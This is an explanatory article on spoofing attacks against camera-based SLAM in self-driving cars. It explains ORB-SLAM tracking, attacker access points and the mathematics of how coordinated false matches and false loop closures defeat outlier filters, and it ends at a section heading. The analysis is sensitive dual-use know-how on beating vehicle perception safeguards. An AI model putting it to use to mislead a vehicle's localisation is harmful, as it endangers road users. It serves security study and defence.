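# Spoofed and corrupted camera images in visual SLAM for autonomous driving

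## How a car estimates its position from camera images

Visual simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) uses camera images to estimate the path of a moving camera while building a map of what it sees. Cars, drones and robots use it to find their pose (position and orientation) when satellite positioning is missing or too coarse. When a camera moves, fixed objects shift across the image, near ones more than far ones. Software can estimate the camera's motion from these shifts by recognising the same features, such as window corners, in successive images. Visual odometry is the part of visual SLAM that estimates motion from one frame to the next, without a global map.

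Anything that alters how points shift between camera images can alter the estimated path. A lamp, a projected video, a printed pattern or a passing lorry can add points to the image that do not belong to the fixed scene. A faulty camera or a tampered data stream can do the same without any change in the street.

The ORB-SLAM programs from the University of Zaragoza show the process well because their code is public and their papers explain the steps. *ORB-SLAM* (Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós, 2015) described a version for one camera. *ORB-SLAM2* (Mur-Artal and Tardós, 2016) added stereo and depth cameras, and *ORB-SLAM3* (Campos, Elvira and colleagues, 2020) added inertial sensors and multiple maps. ORB-SLAM3 remains one of the most widely adopted SLAM algorithms, according to *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). It is also a regular target of attack research.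 For example, *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Deng and colleagues) tested attacks on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and a derivative of ORB-SLAM2.

### One frame through ORB-SLAM3

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that records 10 frames per second moves about 1.4 metres between frames. KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car on urban roads and highways, uses this frame rate. The settings below come mostly from the 2015 paper, and later versions kept its structure.

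The software first looks for keypoints, which are distinctive image points, such as corners, that it may be able to find again. Its detector, FAST, accepts a pixel as a corner if a long enough arc of surrounding pixels is clearly brighter or clearly darker than that pixel. The software runs FAST at eight image scales and keeps about 2,000 corners per KITTI frame. To spread them out, it divides the image into a grid, tries to take at least five corners from each cell, and adjusts the detection threshold where it finds too few. A blank wall therefore still contributes some corners, though they are weaker.

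Each keypoint then gets a descriptor, a short code for the surrounding pixels. In ORB this is a string of 256 bits, and each bit records which of two nearby pixels is brighter. Two descriptors match well when few bits differ. Because the code stores comparisons rather than absolute brightness, it stays nearly the same under moderate changes in exposure and lighting. After this step, ORB-SLAM2 and its successor discard the image and work only with the keypoints. They therefore treat a corner from a projected pattern the same as a corner from a building, unless its position reveals the difference.

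The software next predicts the car's new pose by assuming constant velocity, meaning that the car has moved since the last frame exactly as it did between the previous two frames. Its map contains map points, which are 3D points computed from keypoints seen in several frames. The software uses the predicted pose to calculate where the map points from the last frame should appear in the new image, and searches only near those places for similar descriptors. This is feature matching, which pairs keypoints in two images, or in an image and the map, that seem to show the same physical point. If the search finds too few matches, the software widens the search window.

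The software then uses the matches to correct the guess. Each match has a reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where the map point should appear under the estimated pose and where the match lies. The software adjusts the pose to minimize the combined error. It then projects a larger local part of the map into the image, gathers more matches and adjusts the pose again. In this second round, it skips a map point if the camera now views it from more than 60 degrees off its usual viewing direction, or from a distance at which its descriptor would no longer be valid. The 2015 system took a median of about 31 milliseconds per frame to do all of this on a laptop processor.

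Some matches are always wrong, so the software discards outliers, the matches that don't fit the estimated motion, or gives them less weight. During ordinary tracking, ORB-SLAM does this with a cost function that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. When it has no good first guess, as at start-up, it uses RANSAC, which fits a motion to many small random samples of matches and keeps the motion that most matches support. Both methods depend on the true matches fitting the same motion while the false ones scatter. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker has to shift most of the matches in a frame before the final pose moves much.

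### How the map grows and how it corrects itself

A camera produces too many frames to store them all, so the system keeps a selection, called keyframes, in the map and uses them in later optimisation. The 2015 version makes a frame a keyframe if the system tracks at least 50 points in it but fewer than 90 per cent of those in the reference keyframe, enough frames have passed since the last relocalisation, and the mapping process is free to process it. The two point limits mean that the view must have changed while tracking is still reliable.

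A second process, local mapping, matches each new keyframe's unused keypoints with those of neighbouring keyframes and triangulates new map points from the matches. The system keeps a new point only if tracking finds it in more than a quarter of the frames where it should be visible and it is observed in at least three keyframes. Local mapping then runs bundle adjustment, which jointly adjusts poses and map points to minimise reprojection error, over the keyframes that share points with the new one. The test for new points removes brief glitches but does little against a false point that stays in place for several seconds, because such a point passes the test just as a real one does.

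Small errors still add up. Loop closure corrects the accumulated path when the system recognises a place it has seen before. A third process compares a compact summary of each keyframe's descriptors with those of all earlier keyframes, uses RANSAC to check that the geometry of the two views agrees, and spreads the correction along the whole path. Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós measured the effect on KITTI recording 09, which covers about 465 by 568 metres. Loop closure cut the error from 48.77 metres to 8.36 metres in under half a second of computation, while a hundred rounds of bundle adjustment alone left an error of 18.82 metres.

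The same step can do damage if the recognised place is the wrong one, since it moves the whole map. Xu and colleagues rate a false loop as worse than a missed one, because a vehicle that misses a loop usually gets another chance a few keyframes later. ORB-SLAM required three consistent candidates in a row before accepting a loop. Campos and colleagues replaced this rule with a check against overlapping keyframes that are usually in the map already, so the system can accept a loop without waiting. They made the change to find more loops, and their accuracy tests used ordinary recordings with no attacker, so the tests don't show whether it makes a brief deception easier.

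Tracking is lost when too few matches remain to estimate a pose. With an inertial sensor, ORB-SLAM3 treats tracking as lost when it tracks fewer than 15 map points. For up to five seconds it then estimates the pose from inertial readings while searching a wide image area for the lost points. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 70 metres in that time. If tracking does not recover, the system starts a new map and joins it to the old one if the car returns to a place in the old map. Relocalisation, which means finding the pose again in the stored map, uses the same place recognition as loop closure. In a test with people walking through an indoor scene, the 2015 version of ORB-SLAM recovered a pose for 78 per cent of 859 frames.

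### Why one camera cannot measure distance

A camera records the direction to each point but not its distance. A point at sideways offset X and depth Z appears at an image position proportional to X/Z, so doubling both leaves that position unchanged. A drive through a city would therefore produce the same images as a half-length drive through a perfect half-size model. A system with one camera (a monocular system) can recover the shape of its path, but it needs other information to determine the absolute scale. The scale of the estimated path can also drift during a trip, so that the last kilometre comes out longer or shorter than the first.

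Two cameras a known distance apart, called the baseline, can measure depth. A point at depth d appears shifted between the left and right images by f·b/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the baseline, so the software can calculate d from the shift. ORB-SLAM2 uses this depth from a single frame only for points closer than 40 baselines, about 22 metres with KITTI's 54-centimetre rig. For an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, the shift at that distance is 17.5 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the depth by roughly 6 per cent. At 100 metres the shift is under 4 pixels, and the same error changes the depth by about a quarter or more. Far points still help to estimate the camera's rotation.

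The published errors on KITTI show how much the second camera is worth.

| KITTI recording | Area (m) | Loop in the route | One camera, *ORB-SLAM* (m) | Stereo, Mur-Artal and Tardós (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 564 × 496 | yes | 6.68 | 1.3 |
| 01 (highway) | 1157 × 1827 | no | tracking lost | 10.4 |
| 05 | 479 × 426 | yes | 8.23 | 0.8 |
| 08 | 808 × 391 | no | 46.58 | 3.6 |
| 09 | 465 × 568 | yes | 7.62 | 3.2 |

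Recording 08 has no loop, so nothing corrects the monocular system's scale drift. The system also needs two keyframes to place a point, but on the highway in recording 01, nearby points stay in view for only a few frames and disappear before the second keyframe.

An inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, is the other common source of scale. Its acceleration readings are in metres per second squared, so the software can scale the camera's path to match them. Campos and colleagues report a scale error of 5 per cent after two seconds and 1 per cent after fifteen, on recordings from a small drone. They note that slow motion can leave the scale poorly determined. A car cruising at constant speed on a straight road has a similar problem because its accelerometer measures little besides gravity. On long outdoor walks with few close features, the system built by Campos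 and colleagues drifted by 10 to 70 metres.

### How researchers measure the error

The usual score is the absolute trajectory error (ATE), the distance between the estimated and true paths after alignment, normally as a root mean square in metres. Alignment is necessary because a SLAM system places its origin wherever it started, and its axes point wherever the camera first looked. Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, set out the definition:

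ATE = min over s, R, t of √[ (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − (s·R·eᵢ + t)‖² ]

Here gᵢ is the true position at frame i, eᵢ the estimated one, R a rotation, t a shift and s a scale factor. The computation has four steps before the final average:

1. Subtract from each path its mean position.
2. Find the rotation that best turns the estimated path onto the true one, through a standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition).
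3. Find the scale factor that best fits the two.
4. Compute the shift that brings the mean positions together.

For a system that knows its own scale, such as a stereo system, researchers fix s at 1 and align only rotation and shift. For a single camera they let s vary, which can greatly affect comparisons. Suppose an attack made a monocular system overestimate every distance by 10 per cent along a straight road of one kilometre. Measuring from its starting point, the car would place itself 100 metres too far ahead by the end. If s can vary, the ATE is zero. If s is fixed at 1, it is about 29 metres, because the alignment spreads the error over both ends of the path. Campos and colleagues point to a milder case in their own data, where the monocular version had an ATE of 3.9 centimetres indoors and the stereo version 6.8. They explain that the single camera's advantage is only apparent, since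 its path received the extra scale correction.

Averages also hide short failures. If a car's estimated position is 10 metres off to the side for a tenth of the frames and perfect otherwise, the ATE is at most 3 metres, less than the width of a typical lane. Researchers disagree about the metric's worst fault. Lee and Civera stress that a few gross outliers make it nearly insensitive to the accuracy of the rest of the path, and they propose a measure based on medians. *VOCA* (2026), a study of stereo visual odometry, contains a similar warning that a few moments can dominate the score. In *SpatialArena*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point instead to the alignment step, which hides error by shifting the fit towards the failed frames. They found that standard alignment understated the error of failing methods by a factor of up to 2.6. Alignment is also unstable on nearly straight routes,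 which are common in driving, because positions along a line do not reveal roll around that line. Their remedy uses camera orientations as well as positions and gives gross errors little weight.

For an attack study, the safest figures are the absolute trajectory error (ATE) with its type of alignment, the largest error at any moment, and the same system's result on the clean recording. Tests on nearly all such recordings are open-loop, meaning the pose estimate is not used to steer the vehicle. In a closed-loop test it is, so a wrong pose changes what the camera sees next.

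### Systems that learn the geometry

Newer systems replace parts of this chain with neural networks, and the smallest change is in matching. Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Optimizing Attention-Based Sparse Matching for Diverse Local Features*, kept ORB keypoints but replaced the usual nearest-descriptor rule with LightGlue, a trained network that uses the positions and descriptors of all keypoints in both images together. This raised the score on a standard test of relative camera pose from 10.1 to 45.7 out of 100. Wang suggests that such matching could take over loop closure in ORB-SLAM3.

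*MASt3R-SLAM* (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2024) uses a network that takes two images and predicts a 3D position for every pixel of both, without a corner detector or ORB descriptors. The system matches pixels through these predictions, estimates the pose from the directions to the matched points, and runs at 15 frames per second without prior calibration of the camera. It still uses keyframes, loop closure and global optimisation. Scale also remains a problem. It varied between predictions even though some of the training data was in true metres, so the system optimises a scale factor with every pose. *VGGT-SLAM* (2025) describes a related design, in which a network turns batches of images from one uncalibrated camera into small maps, and a classical optimiser joins them and closes loops.

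These learned systems are not yet a proven substitute for classical ones such as ORB-SLAM3 on long drives. Chen and colleagues ranked VGGT-SLAM eleventh in their SLAM task, behind several other learned methods. On long public recordings, including KITTI, the best of seven learned systems drifted by 14.5 per cent and the median one by 83.4 per cent. Their benchmark did not include ORB-SLAM3, so it does not show which approach is better. MASt3R-SLAM has no corner detector for an attack tuned to FAST corners to exploit, but a misleading scene still reaches the network, and a false loop can still distort the map.

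### Where cars use it

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, reports that self-driving cars usually find their position from satellite signals or by matching camera images to a detailed stored map. Neither method is reliably precise enough for lane-level driving, so these cars depend heavily on sensor fusion, which combines camera estimates with satellite positioning, LiDAR (laser ranging), inertial sensors or wheel speed. Ground robots and drones more often build their own map as they go and fuse visual odometry with wheel or inertial data. A camera error therefore has less direct influence in a typical self-driving car than in a small robot that relies on one camera.

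A car that matches images to a stored map can keep that map fixed, unlike in full SLAM. ORB-SLAM2 has a mode that does this by switching off mapping and loop closure and only tracking the camera. Mur-Artal and Tardós recommend it for well-mapped areas that have not changed much. A fixed map prevents attackers from permanently adding false points, but they can still corrupt the pose estimate in each frame.

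Xu and colleagues consider camera SLAM most useful indoors, where satellite signals do not reach, and treat it as a supplement outdoors. One indoor use is automated parking in a covered garage, where the car moves slowly and may repeat the same route every day. Many of the most distinctive corners in the garage belong to other parked cars, which change between visits. Cars also need camera SLAM as a fallback in tunnels and on streets between tall buildings, where they drive faster.

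Some driving systems have no separate SLAM module. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking, so there may be no explicit pose for an attacker to shift. Designers can also give the network a satellite position or wheel speed. Corrupted images can mislead such a network too, but an ATE measured on ORB-SLAM3 does not predict by how much. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their review. They describe a typical design, and any particular production car may use a different one.

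### What an attacker can touch and know

Spoofing a sensor means deliberately causing it to report something false. A light pattern that produces stable false keypoints spoofs a camera, whereas a bright lamp that washes out the image only blinds it. Zhang and colleagues divide attacks into those on the sensor hardware and those that manipulate sensor data. For cameras, it helps to distinguish four points of access, ordered from the street to the software.

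| Point of access | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Printed patterns, placed objects, video projected onto a wall or road | Access to a place on the route |
| The light entering the lens | A lamp, laser or projector aimed at the camera | A line of sight to the camera while the car passes |
| The sensor electronics | Electromagnetic interference with the chip or its signals | Closeness to the camera and suitable equipment |
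| The image stream | Replaced, repeated, delayed or deleted frames | A way into the car's cables, computer or software |

The last two can produce an injected frame, which is an image or part of one that reaches the software without coming from the scene through the lens. Access to the stream gives the most control, but an intruder with that access may have simpler ways to cause harm. Changes to the scene need no contact with the car, but they must work from many angles and distances as it drives past.

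An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. An attacker who knows nothing about the system can still put up a high-contrast pattern, without knowing whether it will work. An attacker who knows the route can look in advance for places where natural keypoints are scarce, and Xu and colleagues automate this kind of search. An attacker who knows the algorithm can also work out which false matches will pass its filters. Anyone can study the ORB-SLAM3 algorithm because its code is public. A car maker's own settings and fusion rules are harder to obtain, so a result that assumes the attacker knows them describes a stronger attacker than most.

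Weather and faults can cause the same errors as an attack. Rain, fog and glare mostly remove or scatter matches, which can lead to tracking loss. A frozen camera is more misleading, because repeated copies of one frame agree perfectly and indicate that the car is standing still. A large lorry that fills the view moves as one body and can pull the position estimate along with it. Intent separates an attack from these cases, but it can't be seen in the image. When Zhang and colleagues grade the errors that attacks cause, their lowest grade of intensity covers errors that nobody could tell from a harmless fault.

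## What the mathematics of pose estimation predicts

A visual SLAM system computes each pose by least squares, so algebra alone predicts much of how false matches can affect the path. The predictions assume simple scenes and leave out most image noise, but they show how large an error to expect and when a filter stops working.

### From a pixel shift to a movement of the car

Im (2024), in *Notes on Various Errors and Jacobian Derivations for SLAM*, derives the standard form of the problem. A map point P has fixed coordinates in the world. The pose consists of a rotation R and a translation t, which convert P into coordinates measured from the camera: (X, Y, Z) = R·P + t, with X pointing right, Y down and Z forward. A camera with focal length f (in pixels) and image centre (cx, cy) should then show the point at

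p̂ = ( f·X/Z + cx , f·Y/Z + cy )

The software found the match at pixel p, so the reprojection error is e = p − p̂. The best pose minimises the sum of the squared errors over all matches:

min over R, t of Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̂ᵢ(R, t)‖²

Rotations make this problem nonlinear, and no formula solves it in one step. The usual method, Gauss-Newton, starts from a guess, such as the constant-velocity prediction, and replaces each p̂ with a straight-line approximation. The slopes of that approximation form a matrix J, the Jacobian, which gives the number of pixels a point moves for a small change in each of the six pose parameters. The best small correction to the pose is

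δ = (Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ)⁻¹ · Σ Jᵢᵀeᵢ

The software applies δ, recomputes the errors and repeats until the correction is negligible.

The entries of J follow from the chain rule. A small translation adds (tx, ty, tz) to the point's camera coordinates, and a small rotation ω adds the cross product ω × (X, Y, Z). Differentiating the projection formula gives these slopes:

| Pixel movement | tx | ty | tz | ωx (pitch) | ωy (yaw) | ωz (roll) |
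|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | f/Z | 0 | −fX/Z² | −fXY/Z² | f(1 + X²/Z²) | −fY/Z |
| Vertical | 0 | f/Z | −fY/Z² | −f(1 + Y²/Z²) | fXY/Z² | fX/Z |

Im's final matrix misprints f(1 + X²/Z²) as f(1 + X²)/Z², but multiplying out the factors printed just before it gives the entries above. All six columns describe the scene's motion relative to the camera, so the car's motion is the opposite.

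The translation columns are in pixels per metre and shrink with distance. With a focal length of 718 pixels, close to that of KITTI's cameras, a one-pixel horizontal shift corresponds to 7 millimetres of sideways motion for a point 5 metres away, 2.8 centimetres at 20 metres and 11 centimetres at 80 metres. The rotation columns are in pixels per radian and hardly depend on distance. A yaw (a turn to the left or right) of 0.08 degrees moves every point near the image centre by one pixel. Forward motion pushes points weakly outward from the centre. A point 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side moves 9 pixels per metre driven, so a false outward shift of one pixel corresponds to 11 centimetres of forward travel.

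These units reveal a mistake in the attack paper *I Can See the Light* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021). The paper prints the same matrix with the translation columns on the left, but its text assigns those three columns to rotation and the rest to translation. The mix-up is easy to make because both column orders are common. Im puts rotation first, whereas *STaR* (2021) and *MAC-I²* (2026) put translation first. *I Can See the Light* then uses the swapped columns to derive conditions for steering the estimated path. Those conditions also compare changes in the Jacobian with changes in the pose, which have different units, and they leave out the error e, without which there is no correction, so they can't be used to predict where the estimate will go. The paper's physical experiment with infrared lamps does not depend on them.

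### How a small shared shift adds up

Suppose that all matched points lie 20 metres away and near the image centre, and that 30 per cent of the matches in one frame shift 2 pixels to the right while the rest stay in their correct positions. Every match has the same Jacobian entry, so the least-squares answer is the mean shift, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 pixels. With a focal length of 718 pixels, this equals 0.6 × 20/718 metres, or about 1.7 centimetres, of sideways motion. If the shift is interpreted as yaw instead, it equals 0.6/718 radians, or about 0.05 degrees.

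If the error repeats over 50 frames with no correction, it reaches 0.84 metres or 2.4 degrees. The yaw error does more harm. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, the car covers about 69 metres in that time, and the growing heading error shifts its estimated position sideways by about 1.5 metres. Each further metre of driving adds 4 centimetres to the sideways error, even if the false matches have stopped.

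Whether the estimated motion is translation or yaw depends on the other points. Sideways translation shifts near points in the image more than far ones, while yaw shifts points at the edge of a KITTI image about 75 per cent more than points at its centre. A uniform shift across points at many depths therefore looks mostly like yaw. If all the points lie on one distant wall, the two motions produce almost the same image, and noise determines how the solver divides the shift between them.

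A 2-pixel shift is also small enough to pass the usual outlier test. ORB-SLAM assumes that errors at its finest image scale have a standard deviation of one pixel in each image direction. The sum of the two squared errors then stays below 5.99 in 95 per cent of cases, so the software treats a match as an outlier when it lies more than √5.99 ≈ 2.45 pixels from its predicted position. The false matches start 2 pixels away and end up 1.4 pixels away once the estimate has moved towards them. Ordinary noise would push roughly a fifth of them over the limit, compared with 8 per cent of the true matches, which slightly reduces the false matches' effect on the estimate. Keypoints found at coarser scales have a wider limit, up to nearly 9 pixels at the coarsest of the eight scales, but a lower weight.

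In this simplified scene, false matches that make up 30 per cent of the total cannot pull the estimate by more than about 1 pixel per frame, because a larger shift would leave them more than 2.45 pixels from the fitted pose and the software would discard them. Xu and colleagues are therefore right that a large sudden jump requires control of most of the matches, but a slow drift requires fewer.

The solver's own uncertainty estimate does not show that the result is wrong. *Least Squares Optimization* (2020) explains that the uncertainty of the result is the inverse of the matrix Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ, weighted by the assumed noise. It depends on the geometry and the assumed noise but not on the actual errors. With 200 matches and sideways motion as the only unknown, the calculated standard deviation is about 2 millimetres, while the false shift in the example is 17 millimetres. A fusion system that used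 this number to weight the camera would give the camera far too much weight.

Better noise models may not help against spoofed images. *RaCo* (Shenoi, Lindenberger et al., 2026) trains a network to predict the position uncertainty of each keypoint, so that software can propagate it to the pose estimate. The predicted uncertainty is large in areas with little texture. A sharp false corner on a bare wall might therefore receive more weight than the faint real corners around it, although the paper does not test that case.

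### How an older map limits the drift

The 50-frame calculation describes pure visual odometry, in which each frame's pose is estimated from the last and the errors add up. But ORB-SLAM compares each frame with map points already positioned from older keyframes. If the false group shifts by 2 pixels once and stays there, the pose error stays at 1.7 centimetres. To keep moving the estimate, the group has to move further in every frame. By the second frame it is 4 pixels from its place in the map. An error of 2.8 pixels remains after the pose is fitted, so ORB-SLAM starts to discard the group.

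The drift can continue only if the error enters the map, which happens when the system adds keyframes with slightly wrong poses and triangulates new points from them. If the car in the example created a keyframe every five frames, 50 frames would allow ten steps of 1.7 centimetres, or 17 centimetres in total. Bundle adjustment would reduce this further as long as older points remained in view. On a fast road, old points leave the view within seconds, so the map limits drift less there than in a car park.

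Xu and colleagues consider it favourable to an attacker when a car waits at a red light for 600 to 900 frames without new keyframes. In their preliminary test on a KITTI recording, they shifted a subset of features slightly over 50 frames while the car waited and then turned right, and the estimated path was clearly wrong. The algebra suggests that the wait alone should matter less than they argue, because a stationary car keeps comparing its view with the same map. The turn adds new keyframes and points, through which the error can enter the map.

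### RANSAC as a vote

When the system has no good first guess of the motion, it relies on RANSAC. RANSAC repeatedly draws a few matches at random, computes a motion from them, and counts how many other matches fit that motion within the outlier limit. It keeps the motion with the highest count.

The number of draws needed depends on the share w of true matches, the sample size s, and the probability p with which at least one sample should contain only true matches:

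N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − wˢ)

With 70 per cent true matches, samples of four and p = 0.99, wˢ is 0.24 and N is 17 draws. ORB-SLAM uses samples of eight at start-up for scenes that are not flat, which raises N to 78.

Scattered false matches lose this vote even when they are in the majority. If 90 of 300 matches are true and the other 210 lie anywhere within 15 pixels of the right place, a wrong motion gets only about six votes by chance, because the circle of agreement has a radius of 2.45 pixels and covers less than 3 per cent of the search area. The true motion gets about 96 votes, 90 from the true matches and about six by chance. RANSAC needs about 570 draws to find it.

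Now suppose that 180 of the 300 matches are false and move together, while 120 are true. RANSAC selects the false motion because more matches support it. Drawing more samples does not help, because 34 are enough to find the false motion with 99 per cent probability, and it still has the most support however many more are drawn. The formula gives the chance of drawing a clean sample from the group treated as true, but RANSAC cannot check whether that group really is true. *Least Squares Optimization* states the underlying assumption that true matches tend towards a common solution and false ones do not. A large lorry filling the view breaks this assumption as thoroughly as an attacker does.

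The losing group can still be detected, because 120 matches are very unlikely to agree on a second motion by chance. Software could search for that motion after removing the winning group, but ordinary RANSAC discards the losing matches. Choosing correctly between the two groups requires information from outside the image, such as wheel speed or data from an inertial sensor.

The vote counts matches, so an attacker's share of it depends on the scene as well as on the pattern. ORB-SLAM spreads its keypoints over the image, and Xu and colleagues point out that this spreading and the later filters often remove many of the false points packed into a single patch. True matches are fewest in places with few real corners, such as a tunnel or a bare garage wall.

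### Identical points and the filters around the vote

False matches can also shift together when the scene contains no false motion. Identical lamps in a row along a wall have the same descriptors, so the software may match each lamp to its neighbour in the next frame. All these matches then show the same shift of one lamp spacing and support the same wrong motion. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors in their parking-lot experiment to mismatches between identical lamps. The neighbour is out of reach if the search area is narrower than the lamp spacing, but the software widens the area after a poor motion prediction. Many matchers also reject a match if the second-best candidate is nearly as good, which removes the ambiguous lamps but leaves fewer matches.

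*SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* (2017) describes the same difficulty for whole objects. Methods that keep only the largest consistent set of measurements assume that most measurements are assigned to the right object. If a street contains many chairs of one type, keeping a single consistent set per type discards most of the valid data.

ORB-SLAM also checks rotation. Each keypoint has an orientation, computed from the brightness pattern around it, and between two frames all true matches should turn by about the same angle. The software sorts matches into bins by their change in orientation and keeps the three fullest bins. With twelve bins of 30 degrees, a random mismatch has a one-in-four chance of being kept. A pattern that slides sideways without turning has the same near-zero change in orientation as the real scene, so its matches fall into the fullest bin and are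 kept.

The rule that deletes weak map points requires a point to appear in a quarter of the frames, so a lamp lit in a fifth of them fails and a steady lamp passes. The rule can also delete good points, such as a real corner that an object hides for most of its trial period. Xu and colleagues count both effects as ways to corrupt a map.

Geometry adds only a modest check on new points. Two views of a point give four image coordinates, and the point has three unknown coordinates in space, so one equation remains to test whether the match is consistent. This test rejects a false point that moves across the image at right angles to the expected direction, but it accepts one that moves along the expected direction at the wrong speed, and the software then places that point at the wrong depth. A third view adds two more equations, so a point seen in several keyframes is more reliable. To satisfy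 all the equations, a false point must move through the images as a fixed object would over the whole stretch of road.

### How one false loop closure bends a map

Loop closure works on a pose graph, in which each node is a keyframe pose and each link is a measured relative pose between two keyframes. The error of a link is the difference between the measured relative pose and the one computed from the current pose estimates. The solver minimises the sum of squared errors, each divided by its assumed variance.

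On a straight 100-metre street, a SLAM system stores a keyframe every metre. Visual odometry measures each step with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, which gives 20 centimetres for the whole chain. The system then wrongly matches the last keyframe to the first and gives this link a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The distance between the two keyframes is zero according to the link and 100 metres according to odometry. Least squares divides this difference in proportion to the variances, 0.04 to 0.01 square metres, so it shortens the chain by 80 metres. The estimated street is 20 metres long, with keyframes 20 centimetres apart.

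One wrong link out of 101 shrinks the street because squaring makes large errors dominate. If the street stayed straight, the squared errors, measured in standard deviations, would sum to 1,000,000, all from the false link. Shrinking the street reduces the sum to 200,000, with 160,000 from the hundred odometry links, each wrong by 80 centimetres, and 40,000 from the false link, which is still wrong by 20 metres. In a real map with side streets and neighbouring links, the same pull also bends the surroundings. Graham's (2015) MIT doctoral thesis warns that a single faulty measurement can cause a navigation system to fail catastrophically.

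An error of 100 metres is easy to detect because it is more than 400 times the combined standard deviation. With a limit of three standard deviations, however, a false loop on this street passes if its error is no more than 0.67 metres. After 10 kilometres without correction, the same odometry has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so a false loop can pass with an error of 6 metres. Heading errors make real drift grow even faster. A false loop is therefore hardest to recognise after a long drive, when loop closure is most useful.

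### Robust estimators and what they guarantee

Researchers have developed many ways to keep such errors out of the solution. Carlone's *Robust Estimation*, a lecture for an MIT course on visual navigation, divides them into two formulations. M-estimation keeps all measurements but limits the influence of bad ones, while maximum consensus looks for the largest set of measurements that agree.

M-estimation replaces the squared error with a function ρ(u) that grows more slowly for large errors u. In each iteration the solver multiplies a measurement's ordinary least-squares contribution by the weight ρ′(u)/u. The Huber function, which ORB-SLAM uses in tracking, limits the pull of each measurement. On the 100-metre street, applying it to the false loop link with the common threshold of 1.345 standard deviations reduces the shift at the end of the street from 80 metres to 54 centimetres. But the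 pull does not fall to zero for large errors, and ten such links would shift the end of the street by 5.4 metres. According to *CLIPPER* (2024), the Huber function withstands up to 50 per cent outliers in theory but often fails with fewer.

Other functions reduce a measurement's influence towards zero when its error is very large. Truncated least squares stops counting an error beyond a threshold, and the Geman-McClure function levels off smoothly. These functions remove gross outliers almost completely, but they give the cost several local minima, and the solver may settle in the wrong one. *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) adds that the starting guess, which now matters more, often comes from the same contaminated data. *IPC* (2024) calls finding a good threshold a non-trivial task.

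This dependence on the starting guess can help tracking. If 60 per cent of the matches are false and suddenly jump together by 20 pixels, the Huber solution follows them. Truncated least squares, started from a good constant-velocity prediction, stays with the true 40 per cent because the false matches lie beyond its threshold. The same dependence harms tracking once the prediction is wrong.

Switchable constraints, which *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (2018) credits to Sünderhauf and Protzel, give each loop link its own switch s between 0 and 1. The solver chooses the switches together with the poses and minimises s²u² + λ(1 − s)² for each link, where u is the link's error and λ is the penalty for switching the link off. For a given u, the best switch is s = λ/(λ + u²), and the minimised expression becomes λu²/(λ + u²), which is the Geman-McClure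 function again and never exceeds λ. A related method, dynamic covariance scaling, adjusts each link's assumed variance instead of adding switches. Both methods limit the effect of one false loop, but neither guarantees that the solver finds the best set of switches.

Graduated non-convexity (GNC) reduces the dependence on the starting guess. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the algorithm, which starts from an ordinary least-squares solution. The solver then weights each measurement by its error and a control parameter μ, solves again, halves μ, and repeats until μ reaches 1. A large μ makes the cost nearly quadratic, and μ = 1 restores the full robust function. For Geman-McClure, the weight is (μc²/(u² + μc²))², where u is the measurement's error and c is the largest error that a true measurement should have.

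Suppose that 30 per cent of the matches are off by 20 pixels in the same direction and the rest are exact. The first estimate is the mean, 6 pixels, so the true matches have errors of 6 pixels and the false ones 14. When μc² equals 36, the true matches get a weight of 0.25 and the false ones 0.024, and the next estimate falls to 0.8 pixels. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (Yang, Antonante and colleagues, 2019) reports that GNC withstood 70 to 80 per cent outliers in tests without a starting guess, but that it does not guarantee the best solution.

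The original form of GNC processes all the data at once, which was too slow for a moving vehicle. McGann, Rogers and Kaess (2022) adapted it in *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)* to update a map as measurements arrive. They argue that wrong matches will always reach this stage, because finding the correct matches among similar-looking places is computationally intractable in general, and practical systems only approximate it. *riMESA* (2026), a study of SLAM with several cooperating robots, describes methods of this kind as the most promising at present.

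Consensus methods search for the largest set of measurements that all agree. An exact search takes too long, so pairwise consistency maximisation tests only pairs. It builds a graph in which each measurement is a point and a line joins each compatible pair, then looks for the largest group in which every pair is joined. Three measurements can agree in pairs without all fitting one map, and *riMESA* lists this approximation and the computing time among the method's weaknesses.

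Certifiable estimators offer the strongest guarantee. They replace the difficult problem with a semidefinite program, a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. If the solution is also valid for the original problem, it comes with a certificate that it is optimal. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) reviews this approach and proves that robust estimation is inapproximable in the worst case. No such method can therefore succeed on every input, so a particular run may not produce a certificate.

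| Method | What it guarantees | Share of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | No protection | One can be enough |
| Huber function | A ceiling on the pull of each measurement | 50 per cent in theory, often less |
| Truncated or Geman-McClure function | Almost no pull from gross outliers, if the start is good | No general figure |
| Switchable constraints | A ceiling on the cost of each rejected loop | No general figure |
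| GNC | No guarantee of the best solution | 70 to 80 per cent in tests |
| Pairwise consistency | A large set whose members agree in pairs | Works while the true set is the largest |
| Certifiable estimator | Proof of the lowest cost, when the certificate holds | No fixed figure |

### Why agreement among false points defeats the guarantees

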